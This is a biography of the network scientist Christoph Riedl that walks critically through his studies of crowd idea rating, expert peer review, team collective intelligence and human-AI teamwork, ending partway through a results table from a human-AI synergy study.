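# Christoph Riedl: a professional biography, from collective intelligence research to AI teammates

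## Munich and Harvard, 2002–2013: how crowds produce and judge ideas

Christoph Riedl is a professor of information systems and network science at Northeastern University in Boston who studies why some groups solve problems better than others. Northeastern made him a full professor in autumn 2024, with three quarters of the post in the D'Amore-McKim School of Business and one quarter in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences. He first studied crowds on the internet, then human teams, and now also studies teams that include AI.

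Riedl's doctorate was in information systems, a field between computer science and business studies. Its researchers study how people and organisations use computing, and how a system's design changes the work people do with it. A typical question is whether nurses make fewer mistakes after a hospital replaces paper charts with tablets. Crowdsourcing means putting a problem to a large, open group of people, often online and often as a contest. Starbucks, for example, invited customers to post suggestions on a website called MyStarbucksIdea. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to perform well across many kinds of task, as distinct from the ability of its members. A residents' committee that runs a good street party and keeps sound accounts has more of it than a committee of cleverer people who do both badly. Riedl's Munich papers used the term more loosely, to mean the pooled judgement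 of many people.

### Training in Munich

Riedl earned three degrees at Technische Universität München: a bachelor's in computer science (2002–2006), then a master's (2006–2007) and a doctorate (2007–2011) in information systems. Helmut Krcmar, also at the Munich university, co-authored most of his papers from those years, and Jan Marco Leimeister of the University of Kassel co-authored many of them. They wrote about cloud computing, the quality of online services and how firms get new ideas. In 2011 Gabler published Riedl's monograph, *Tool-Supported Innovation Management in Service Ecosystems*. The title combines two of his interests from the period: software that helps firms manage new ideas, and "service ecosystems", networks of firms whose online services build on one another.

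By then, collecting ideas had become easy. Dell's IdeaStorm and MyStarbucksIdea each held far more than 10,000 user suggestions, and no firm had the staff to read them all carefully. The operators of such sites let users do the first sorting, mostly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Which rating scale finds the good ideas?

*Rating Scales for Collective Intelligence in Innovation Communities* (2010) tested whether those buttons work. Riedl was the first author and wrote it with Ivo Blohm (then also in Munich), Leimeister and Krcmar. Two German federal ministries paid for parts of the research.

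The ideas came from a real contest in summer 2008, in which users of business software made by the German company SAP proposed 58 improvements and additions to it. A jury of seven professors, SAP employees and staff of SAP's university competence centres scored the ideas on 15 items covering novelty, feasibility, relevance and elaboration (how fully the proposer had worked the idea out). The researchers chose 24 ideas, eight each of high, medium and low quality. In late 2009 they randomly assigned participants, most of them information systems students, to one of three versions of a website. After exclusions, 94 people had voted each idea up or down, 103 had given each one to five stars, and 116 had rated each separately for novelty, value, feasibility and elaboration. Nobody could see anyone else's ratings.

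To measure decision quality, the researchers took the five best and five worst ideas by the jury's scores, counted how many each participant had classified correctly, and subtracted the number classified the wrong way round. Thumbs voters got the most ideas right but also the most wrong, presumably because having only two buttons turned even weak opinions into firm judgments. The four-part scale had clearly the best net score, and stars did no better than thumbs.

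The pooled rankings differed even more sharply. The researchers averaged the ratings in each group and compared the resulting order with the jury's. The correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation) was 0.04 for thumbs, 0.08 for stars and 0.62 for the four-part scale.

Riedl and colleagues explained the failure of quick ratings with a model from survey research, in which a rater understands the idea, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and then maps it to one of the available answers. They argued that the scale matters mostly at the last step. Someone who finds an idea original but unworkable cannot express that with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some voters also voted mostly one way, such as 20 up and 4 down, which leaves little basis for ranking the ideas. Knowledge of SAP software did not measurably affect accuracy, whichever scale people used.

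The thumbs and star rankings came from separate groups of people, yet the researchers found a correlation of 0.97 between them. This counts against their description of the thumbs results as "near-random". Both groups were evidently responding to something quite consistent that the jury had not scored. The paper's second explanation, that quick ratings may record how popular an idea is and detailed ratings how good it is, fits this better. In line with this, the researchers advised site operators to keep thumbs as a public signal of popularity and to collect detailed quality ratings separately, with other people's scores hidden.

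The size of the detailed scale's advantage is uncertain. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the research group later reported a rank-order correlation of 0.47 for the same test. The four-part scale also repeated the jury's criteria. All participants had read instructions that named those criteria, but only those using this scale saw them at every rating, so some of their agreement with the jury may come from the shared criteria. Thumbs voters had to vote on every idea and had no neutral option, whereas visitors to a real site can skip ideas.

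In a later journal article, *The Effect of Rating Scales on Decision Quality and User Attitudes*, Riedl, Blohm and colleagues (2012) again found that a scale with several criteria led to better decisions than a scale with one. The advantage was smaller for ideas with longer descriptions.

### Rating against trading

A crowd can also bet in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, such as a candidate's election. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 60 cents, the traders together put the chance of the event at roughly 60 per cent. Companies including Google and Microsoft have run such markets among their staff. A market in product ideas, known as a preference market, has no such event to determine the payout, so it needs a substitute, such as an expert panel's verdict.

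Blohm, Riedl, Leimeister and Krcmar first compared the methods in *Idea Evaluation Mechanisms for Collective Intelligence* (2011). In a test with 448 participants, the scale with several criteria beat six market designs. Blohm, Riedl and colleagues then investigated why in *Rate or Trade?* (2016), a study led by Blohm with Riedl as second author. They ran the experiment in November 2010, when Riedl was still in Munich.

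The researchers randomly assigned participants, again mostly students, to a rating scale or a market and analysed results from 120 of them. Both groups judged the same 24 SAP ideas over two weeks. Traders started with 5,000 units of play money. They could buy "TOP" contracts on ideas they expected to be among the best five and "FLOP" contracts on ideas they expected to fall outside the top five. Each correct contract paid 100 units at the end.

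The measure of decision quality was more careful than in 2010. Blohm and colleagues built three separate rankings instead of relying on one jury: one from 11 referees, one from four experts who traded the ideas among themselves for an hour, and one from focus groups with 28 professional SAP users. Participants earned points for correctly sorting the eight best and eight worst ideas and lost points for reversing them. Confident judgements counted up to three times as much as hesitant ones.

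Raters averaged 5.93 points and traders 2.31, although the traders had spent at least 90 minutes longer on the site. Raters also found their tool easier to use (4.14 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute part of the raters' advantage to that ease. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in scores, because the researchers randomised the tool but not how easy people found it, which they measured with a questionnaire afterwards. People who grasp software ideas quickly may find any tool easy and also judge the ideas well.

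Most of the gap between raters and traders came from the bad ideas. On the worst eight, raters scored 4.24 and traders 1.31. On the best eight, the scores were 1.69 and 1.01, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blohm and colleagues suspected that traders facing a hard choice could follow the price and so rely on other people's judgement, which raters could not do. They recommended that firms ask crowds to screen out poor ideas instead of following the usual practice of asking them to pick the best ones.

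The evidence against markets is weaker for a firm that only wants the crowd's final ranking. With all users pooled, both methods earned 11 points, and ratings had a somewhat lower average ranking error (0.65 against 0.75). The researchers found significant differences when they repeated the comparison with one idea left out each time, but these repeats share nearly all of their data, so the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also acknowledged that traders may have been betting on what experts would think rather than on the ideas.

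### Harvard and the judgement of experts

In 2011 Riedl moved to Harvard University as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Business School and the Institute for Quantitative Social Science. A fellowship from the German Research Foundation supported him until 2013. At Harvard he joined a study of how experts reach their scores, after the Munich experiments had used expert opinion as the standard for judging everyone else.

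*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) examined how research proposals are reviewed. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Riedl listed their names alphabetically and declared equal contributions. They submitted the paper in December 2012, and it appeared in print after Riedl had left for Northeastern.

The team worked with the administrators of a US medical school to alter a real grant competition on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The first round drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long on average, and the best 12 won $2,500 each. The organisers recruited 142 evaluators from the university's faculty. Some had published on the disease, some had only co-authored with people who had, and some had no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal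 pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who their evaluators were.

In most research on peer review, an administrator has usually chosen the specialist for each proposal, for reasons that may be related to the proposal's quality. Random assignment removes this problem, because chance determined whether a proposal went to a close specialist or a distant one.

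To measure intellectual distance, the researchers used Medical Subject Headings, the standard keywords that librarians assign to articles in PubMed, a database of life-science publications. A professional librarian coded each proposal with these terms, about 12 on average out of a vocabulary of 26,579. A proposal thus becomes a long list *p* of ones and zeros, one entry per term, and an evaluator a list *e* that counts how many of that person's papers carry each term. The angle θ between the two lists, treated as arrows in space, follows from

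cos θ = (p · e) / (|p| |e|)

If a proposal and an evaluator share no terms, the arrows representing them are at a right angle and the distance is at its maximum. The researchers converted the distances to percentiles, from the closest pair to the most distant.

Novelty depends only on the proposal. The researchers calculated the share of a proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in the roughly 21 million articles in PubMed, and converted that share into a percentile as well. A proposal with N terms contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 12 terms contains 66.

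Their main model for distance was

score = β × distance + proposal effect + evaluator effect + error

The proposal effect accounts for qualities that raise or lower a proposal's score with every evaluator, and the evaluator effect accounts for how generous each person is in general. β then measures the effect of distance, estimated at 0.86 points between the closest and most distant pairs, or 1.10 in a version without the full evaluator effects. Specialists were thus harsher on work close to their own. For comparison, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers removed both effects. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators alone moved each one by about 32 places on average, compared with about 50 for two randomly shuffled lists of 150.

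Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. If distance only made judgement less precise, distant evaluators' scores should have been more scattered but had the same average. Instead, their scores were no more scattered and their average was higher. If specialists were marking down rivals, the effect should have been strongest for work very close to their own, or for work that was both close and novel, but neither pattern appeared. The researchers favoured the third explanation, that attention and knowledge are limited. On this account, specialists notice more in a proposal than outsiders do, and much of what they notice is flaws.

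More novel proposals also received lower scores, by an estimated 2.67 points from the least to the most novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this, while among conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the score. The novelty estimate deserves much less confidence than the one for distance, because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to a proposal. They instead controlled statistically for topic, the author's record and features of the text. They had that information for only 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 50 proposals with some 14 evaluators each. Without the controls, the estimate shrinks to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues took the growth of the effect under added controls as a sign that hidden differences in quality were not producing it, but that growth also means the finding depends heavily on having chosen the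 right controls.

The design also limits both results because nobody knows how good the proposals really were. The researchers could not rule out that very novel projects fail more often, and a harsh specialist may have been right. The setting was also unusual, with one university, short proposals and no discussion among evaluators. An earlier study by Li found the opposite bias, in favour of work close to the reviewers' own, in review committees at the US National Institutes of Health, where members meet and know the applicants' names.

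The Harvard results make the expert jury a less reliable benchmark for the Munich experiments. A jury's ranking depends partly on how close its members are to the subject, so a crowd that disagrees with seven SAP specialists has not necessarily picked worse ideas.

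## Northeastern from 2013: what makes human groups succeed

Riedl joined Northeastern as an assistant professor in 2013 and shifted from studying how crowds judge ideas to studying how small groups work together. Riedl became an associate professor in 2019 and a full professor in 2024. Riedl is also on the core faculty of the university's Network Science Institute, whose researchers study how connections between people or things affect what they do, and has been a research affiliate of the Center for Collective Intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since autumn 2020.

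Riedl's closest collaborator in these years has been Anita Williams Woolley, who studies organisational behaviour at Carnegie Mellon University. Thomas Malone of MIT's Sloan School of Management joined them on several papers. At Northeastern, Riedl has worked with David Lazer on how products and behaviours spread between people, and with Brooke Foucault Welles on how teams communicate. He has also written with Patrick Forber and Rory Smead about how cooperation, conflict and spite develop in networks. The doctoral students Michael Foley and Zachary Fulker were first authors of most of those papers. Riedl also worked with the postdocs Stefano Balietti, on competition in creative markets, and Samuel Fraiberger. Fraiberger led *Quantifying Reputation and Success in Art*, a 2018 cover story in *Science* on artists' careers, on which Riedl and the network scientist Albert-László Barabási were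 joint last authors.

Riedl also helps run the field's main meeting, the Association for Computing Machinery's Collective Intelligence conference. Its members elected him conference chair for 2020 and 2024, and steering committee chair from 2025.

### Fifty-two teams and a medical kit

The Munich and Harvard studies relied on people's opinions to measure quality, but a NASA contest made an objective measure possible. NASA wanted an algorithm to choose the contents of a space mission's medical kit. A large kit takes up scarce mass and volume, while a poorly stocked one may force the crew to abandon the mission when somebody falls ill. A computer could therefore score every entry on the kit's size and the number of evacuations it avoided in 100,000 simulated flights.

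Riedl and Woolley wrote the resulting paper, *Teams vs. Crowds* (2017), with Riedl as first author. An earlier draft, *From Crowds to Collaborators* (Boudreau, Gaule and colleagues, 2014), lists five authors alphabetically, including Riedl and Woolley, and all five declared equal contributions. The researchers ran the contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers normally compete alone. They randomly sorted 260 participants from 50 countries into 52 teams of five and gave them ten days. The teams competed in virtual rooms of four teams each, and the researchers randomly chose which rooms had a cash prize. As a result, 24 teams competed for $1,000 and 28 for no money, though the best team overall could also win an invitation to a shuttle launch. Teammates were strangers and communicated through a message board that only their own team could see.

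Riedl and Woolley's main interest was in timing. For each team the researchers listed every message and every submission of code, and measured the waits between them. If m is the average wait and σ the standard deviation of the waits, then "burstiness" is

B = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

Suppose a team has five waits of 20 minutes each. The waits do not vary, so σ is 0 and B is −1, the value for perfectly regular activity. Another team has four waits of one minute and one of 96 minutes. The average is still 20 minutes, but σ is 38 and B is about 0.31. Events at random moments give a value near 0, and the maximum is 1. Because B also depends on how many events a team has, the researchers compared each team's value with those of 1,000 random sequences and used the difference as their measure.

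In *“Bursty” Communication Can Help Remote Teams Thrive* (Behavioral Scientist, 2018), Riedl and Woolley reported that teams that communicated in bursts wrote better algorithms. The gain was 24 per cent for each standard deviation of burstiness, after allowing for pay and skill. They suggested that people get the answers they need during a burst and have time to use them in the silence that follows.

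The researchers also measured how varied the conversation was. They used software to sort the 1,741 messages into 100 topics, then calculated how far each message lay from its team's average, using the same kind of angle as the Harvard study of grant proposals. Teams with more varied conversations scored higher, but in the draft this effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included burstiness. The published abstract, which appears in the Network Science Institute's *New paper by NETSI professor Chris Riedl* (2016), lists both as strong predictors. Variety of information did not depend on how many countries a team's members came from. Riedl told Nicodemo (2018), in *Remote workers should ditch long email chains for bursts of communication*, that performance may depend on the information people share and not on the diversity of the people themselves.

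Cash prizes increased the time participants reported working from an average of 5.8 hours to 12.5 hours. Participants sent about three messages each with or without a prize. Each additional active teammate was associated with 41 per cent higher odds that a person would work at all, and each additional message from teammates with about seven more minutes of work.

Riedl and Woolley also wrote that the prizes "did nothing to improve the quality of the work", but the draft's figures don't support a claim that strong. The correlations in Boudreau and colleagues imply that teams with a prize scored about 1,800 points more than the others, when the overall average was 4,171. That difference falls just short of statistical significance, and with only 13 rooms to randomise, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the regressions the difference is only a few hundred points, but they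 hold constant the number of times a team submitted code. Teams with a prize submitted more often, so this adjustment removes part of any effect the prizes had.

The result for skill also needs careful interpretation. TopCoder's ratings of its members, based on past contests, did not significantly predict team scores after adjustment. Before adjustment, teams with higher average ratings did better (a correlation of 0.42). Random assignment also made the teams similar in skill, with average ratings varying less than half as much between teams as ratings did between individuals. Skill could differ much more between teams at a firm that put its five best programmers together.

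The advice to communicate in bursts has the weakest support, because the researchers randomised people's teammates and pay but not when they wrote to each other. A team whose algorithm is going well may have more to discuss. Fewer than half of the participants did any work, so burstiness may partly distinguish active teams from barely active ones. The researchers controlled for the number of messages and submissions, but both were closely correlated with burstiness, and 52 teams is a small sample for separating such related measures. Testing the advice would require randomising the timing of messages. NASA adopted the contest's winning algorithm for planning the kits of future missions, according to Northeastern University's *Crowdsourcing innovation* (2018).

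### Is there a general ability of groups?

A team that designs a good medical kit might be bad at other tasks. In 2010 Woolley, Malone and three colleagues tested whether collective intelligence exists as a single measurable quantity. They gave 192 small groups a series of tasks and looked for a common pattern in the scores. Such tests typically take an hour or two and include brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip.

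Their method, factor analysis, comes from research on individual intelligence. If groups that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, a single hidden quantity might explain why:

score of group i on task j = λⱼ × cᵢ + remainder

Here cᵢ is the group's general ability and λⱼ, the "loading", is how strongly the task depends on it. If the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tasks equals the product of their loadings. For example, tasks with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.3. The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations and calculates how much of the variation in scores the single factor accounts for.

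Woolley and colleagues obtained 43 and 44 per cent in their two studies. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues later found 49 per cent for face-to-face groups and 41 per cent for groups that communicated only by text. These shares can suggest more agreement between tasks than there is. By the simplest calculation, five tasks that all correlate at a modest 0.3 give a first factor covering 44 per cent, and five unrelated tasks still give 20 per cent. For this reason, the original researchers also required that the first factor cover at least twice as much as the second and that the members' own intelligence not explain it.

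Riedl led the largest test of the idea. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which he wrote with Kim, Woolley, Malone and one other colleague, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The data strongly supported a general factor of collective intelligence, and groups with more of it also did better on tasks that weren't used to measure it.

They then used machine learning to rank the predictors of a group's score on the factor. Measures of how the group worked together ranked first and were about twice as important as members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). The group's make-up, chiefly the proportion of women and the spread of ages, ranked after skill, and group size also mattered. Measures of collaboration describe the group at work, so they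 are closer to the result than anything known about the members beforehand, and they can be expected to predict it somewhat better. The ranking therefore does not show that better collaboration would raise a group's score by twice as much as more skilled members would.

Groups with more women scored higher, and social perceptiveness, the ability to read other people's feelings, statistically explained the difference. Researchers in this field usually measure it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that fits the person's state of mind. Engel and colleagues treated the test as a measure of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, know or intend, and found that it predicted collective intelligence equally well whether or not group members could see each other. That is hard to explain if the test measures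 only skill at reading faces. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) points to evidence that many people score near the top of the test, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### The case against a single factor

Critics had disputed the factor before the 2021 analysis appeared. Credé and Howardson re-examined six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups on the test, suggesting that a group's score mostly reflects its members' individual intelligence.

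Rowe, Hattie and Hester published the broadest critique, *g versus c* (2021), a month before Riedl's paper. They collected 14 studies with 19 independent samples, and found that every research team with ties to Woolley had reproduced the factor, while every independent team had partly or wholly failed to. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the relationships they were looking for. Across eight samples, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation. In the five samples that allowed a comparison with IQ, members' average IQ correlated with performance at only 0.06, although three earlier meta-analyses had put the figure at about 0.28.

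The pooled data cover 1,356 groups, which is enough to detect quite weak relationships and so resolves the complaint about size. They also count against the claim that individual ability is all that matters, because measures of collaboration were stronger predictors than skill. The question of independence remains open, because Woolley and Malone had originally proposed the factor, and *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* counts the 2021 paper among the replications by Woolley and her colleagues. Pooling can make an estimate more precise, but it cannot remove a bias that many of the studies share, such as a set of tasks that happens to favour a common factor.

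Later work also suggests that a single factor is too simple. *High-performing teams* (2024) tested several models on small groups and concluded that collective intelligence may have more than one dimension. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalyzed the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with three parts, collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The advantage was clearest in established groups, whose members had had time to learn how to think together. A hierarchical model can still include a general ability above its three parts, so the result refines the 2021 conclusion more than it overturns it. The evidence for some common ability is reasonably good, but researchers agree much less on how large it is and how separate it is from the members' own abilities.

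### Who paid for the research

Research on groups is expensive, and most of the money came from the US military. Riedl's CV of July 2025, on Northeastern University's website, puts total external funding at $5.6 million. These are the external grants of $100,000 or more, with supplements included:

| Years | Funder | Subject, from the grant title | Amount | Riedl's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | Army Research Office | Social networks in joint decision-making | $154,000 | Lead |
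| 2015–2018 | National Science Foundation | Online creative collaboration | $1,208,000 | Lead, with two others |
| 2016–2019 | Office of Naval Research | Large-scale online collaboration | $415,000 | Lead |
| 2016–2019 | DARPA | Collective intelligence in human–computer systems | $800,000 | Co-investigator |
| 2017 | Office of Naval Research | High-performance computing | $920,000 | Co-investigator |
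| 2018–2022 | DARPA | Group learning and collaborative workflows | $250,000 | Lead on a subcontract |
| 2019–2023 | DARPA | Crowdsourcing to fix organisational inefficiencies | $300,000 | Lead on a subcontract |
| 2019–2020 | Army Research Lab | Intelligent agents that help teams | $100,000 | Lead, with one other |
| 2019–2023 | Army Research Lab | Success in "human-autonomy teams" | $1,500,000 | Lead, with one other |

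The listed funding totals $5.67 million, including two small awards from 2025 (a private gift of $17,000 and $10,000 from Schmidt Sciences). Of that, $4.44 million, or 78 per cent, came from the Army, the Navy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US military.

The CV gives the full value of shared projects without dividing it among the investigators, so these figures include money that was not Riedl's to spend. He shared the Navy's $920,000 for computing with six colleagues, and the $800,000 from DARPA with Woolley, Malone and Michael Bernstein of Stanford University. Without those two grants, the military share is still about 69 per cent.

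The grant titles also show when Riedl's subject changed. Up to 2016 they are about people working together online. The 2016 DARPA grant is the first whose title treats people and computers as one system, though the Navy funded work on online collaboration in the same years. In 2017 Northeastern gave Riedl and Foucault Welles $50,000 to record team discussions in a "smart meeting room". Two years later the Army Research Lab began to fund the pair's work on software agents that take part in teams, which led to Riedl's first experiments with AI teammates.

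## From 2019: putting AI into human teams

Riedl's first AI teammate existed only in simulation, in a study led by Samuel Westby of Northeastern's Network Science Institute. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) described a program that estimates what each team member believes from the team's messages to one another. The paper appeared in the 2023 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

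### An agent that tracks what teammates know

Teams often fail to use what their members know. Discussions tend to return to facts everyone knows, while a fact known to only one person may never come up, partly because that person assumes the others know it too. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, which a team can solve only by pooling its members' private information.

In this study, which involved no AI, teams had to solve an art theft. The researchers recruited 145 people online, put them in 29 teams of five and gave each team five minutes to discuss by text chat which of five suspects was guilty. Each member received one clue that the whole team shared and one that nobody else had. The researchers randomly assigned each team a communication network, such as a star or a chain, so some people could write to all four teammates and others to only one. Members then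 answered separately, and 66.2 per cent of them named the right suspect.

Afterwards Westby and Riedl gave each person a simulated agent with access to the same clues and messages. They first coded the messages by hand as "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no" for each suspect. The agent stores one set of probabilities for its own person and another for each teammate in contact with that person. When someone sends a message about a suspect, the agent updates that person's set:

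new probability ∝ old probability × w^(−log old probability)

Here w is the weight of the message, above 1 if it points to the suspect and below 1 if it points away. The sign ∝ means the agent then rescales the five probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a teammate's probabilities all start at 20 per cent and the teammate writes "it's number 4", a message with a weight of 2, suspect 4 rises to 43 per cent, and then to 58 per cent if the teammate repeats the message. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which leaves out the exponent, would give 33 and then 50 per cent. The exponent gives surprising messages more influence and repeated ones less.

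To reach its own answer, the agent combines all the sets:

final probability ∝ own probability × (product of teammates' probabilities)^α

The agent ignores the teammates when α is 0 and gives each of them as much weight as its own person when α is 1. Westby and Riedl treated α as a measure of theory of mind.

The best version of the agent named the culprit 77.2 per cent of the time. Its advantage was largest for people with many contacts. They had access to the most clues but did worse than people with few contacts, probably because they could not keep up with the chat. The 77.2 per cent figure somewhat overstates the agent's accuracy, because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on these same teams. With the weights that best explained people's actual answers, the agent scored 72.8 per cent.

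The difference between the two sets of weights suggests that people underuse hedged messages. A "maybe no" had a weight of 1 for people, which means it had no effect, whereas 0.85 worked better. Westby and Riedl wrote that people also pay too little attention to definite exclusions, but their estimates suggest the opposite. A flat "no" had a weight of 0.1 for people and 0.35 in the best version, and a lower weight rules a suspect out more firmly.

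The researchers then simulated an intervention. Each agent could pass one chat message to each contact, and it chose the message that would bring its estimate of the contact's beliefs closest to the beliefs of its own person. Accuracy rose to 82.1 per cent with these messages and to 79.0 per cent with randomly chosen ones.

All these figures are scores of simulated agents. No person read the extra messages, and people who had made too little use of what their teammates told them might have ignored an agent too. A live agent would also have to interpret the chat without a researcher coding it first. The simulation shows that the chat contained enough information for better answers, but not that a real team with such an agent would reach those answers.

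Measuring theory of mind during a conversation may be the more practical use of the model. The researchers estimated α separately for each person, and it explained 51 per cent of the variation in team performance. This is partly circular, because they estimated α from the same answers that determined performance. Their second measure uses only messages, and rates how informative each one should be, given what its sender had reason to think the recipient knew. Calculated from the first quarter of a team's messages, it explained 8 per cent of the variation in final scores, compared with at most 3 per cent for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test in the 2021 group study. This is promising for a measure that needs no questionnaire, though it comes from one task and only 29 teams.

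### Picking up the AI's words

People tend to adopt the words of whoever they are talking to, including a chatbot. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), Riedl, the first author, and two Northeastern colleagues, Saiph Savage and Josie Zvelebilova, tested whether those words carry over into later conversations between people. The Army Research Laboratory again funded the work. The team has revised the paper since first posting it.

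In one experiment, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot that wrote either warmly or formally. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer, who did not know which version the participant had used. The interviewer asked about the work, such as what approach a customer service team should agree on, and not about the AI.

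People who have just answered the same complaints will share some vocabulary whatever their chatbots wrote. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues counted the words in each spoken remark that also appeared in text from the speaker's own chatbot, then repeated the count with text from a random participant in the other group. Words such as "please" were common in both groups and so cancelled out, whereas "sorry" appeared in the text of 35 participants with the warm chatbot and three with the formal one.

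The average overlap was 3.00 words per remark with the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other, a small difference of about one word in every five remarks. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.0185). A regression with more controls estimated the increase at 16 per cent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 36 per cent. The researchers described this as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, which is too high because 16 per cent of 2.79 is less than half a word.

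It is also unclear whether participants were unconsciously copying the chatbot's style or describing the replies they had just written. Someone who has just written five apologetic replies has good reason to mention apologies when asked how to handle complaints. The result held when the researchers removed remarks that referred to the AI, but that does not rule out the second explanation.

In the other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people, 69 in all, spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" interrupted with hints, which were helpful for half the teams and useless or misleading for the others. Half the teams heard a human-sounding voice and half a robotic one. The assistant was actually a set of recordings played at fixed times, so it could not respond to anything the teams said.

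Here the researchers compared a team's words for objects in the latest hint with its words for objects the hint left out. If a team switches from "diamonds" to "gems" right after a hint about gems, while its other terms stay the same, the switch counts as spillover. On average, the hints raised the share of mentions that used the assistant's term for a central object by 6 percentage points. The estimated rise was 15 points for helpful hints in a human voice, 11 for unhelpful hints in a human voice, 6 for helpful hints in a robotic voice, and about zero for unhelpful hints in a robotic voice. These differences are rough because each group had only five teams.

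The effects on team spirit are even less certain, because the evidence is a count of pronouns from five teams per group. By this measure, teams with the unhelpful robotic assistant were the most cohesive, while those with the unhelpful human-sounding one seldom said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggested that people can unite against an obvious outsider but find it harder to exclude a voice that sounds like one of them.

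The researchers concluded that AI is a "social forcefield" as well as a tool, because it changes how people talk to each other and what they pay attention to. This influence did not seem to depend on trust, since 77 per cent of the puzzle solvers did not see the assistant as part of the team. The researchers want designers to consider the whole team, not just the exchange between one user and a machine.

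The experiments support the claim that an assistant's words spread. They don't show that the effect is specific to AI, because neither had a comparison group that worked without an assistant or from printed instructions. Riedl and colleagues accepted that written instructions would probably have a similar effect, but replied that an organisation can check an instruction sheet line by line and cannot check everything a chatbot will write.

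### Who gains from working with AI?

Riedl next studied performance with Ben Weidmann, a social scientist at University College London. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), they analysed the answers of 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

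Raw scores can mislead here, because a person may happen to get easier questions with the AI than without it. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its basic form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Their version gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. In simplified form, the "ability" in the formula is θ without AI and κ + a with it, where a is the contribution of the particular model. Someone with θ = 0 and κ + a = 1.5 has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly alone and an 82 per cent chance with AI. On a question of difficulty 2, the chances are 12 per cent alone and 38 per cent with AI.

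Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, reported that a model with two abilities per person predicted the answers better than a model with one, by a margin five times its standard error. This is evidence that skill with AI is not just general ability.

Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama by 23, compared with when the same people worked alone. Weaker participants gained the most, but the strongest still had the best scores with AI.

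In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They called it "augmentation" when people with AI did better than people alone, and "synergy" only when they also did better than the AI alone. By these definitions, the gains of 29 and 23 points are augmentation. On average, the experiments showed augmentation, with a gain of 0.64 standard deviations, but no synergy, because the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone. Combinations did better than both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own.

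The AI's score alone is harder to pin down than it seems. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people got about 56 per cent of the questions right alone, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. On those figures, people working with either model would easily beat both partners. But Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested the same two models on the same subjects, in a Microsoft Research study that was probably the source of the 667 people's data. They measured each model's solo score in two ways: by making it reply with a single letter, and by letting it write a full answer. The results for GPT-4o, in per cent correct, were:

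| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone, one letter | GPT-4o alone, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 92 | 74 | 99 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 70 | 49 | 85 |
| College maths | 28 | 52 | 44 | 73 |
| Physics | 55 | 84 | 96 | 97 |
| Moral reasoning | 73 | 79 | 80 | 72 |
| All questions | 58 | 78 | 71 | 87 |

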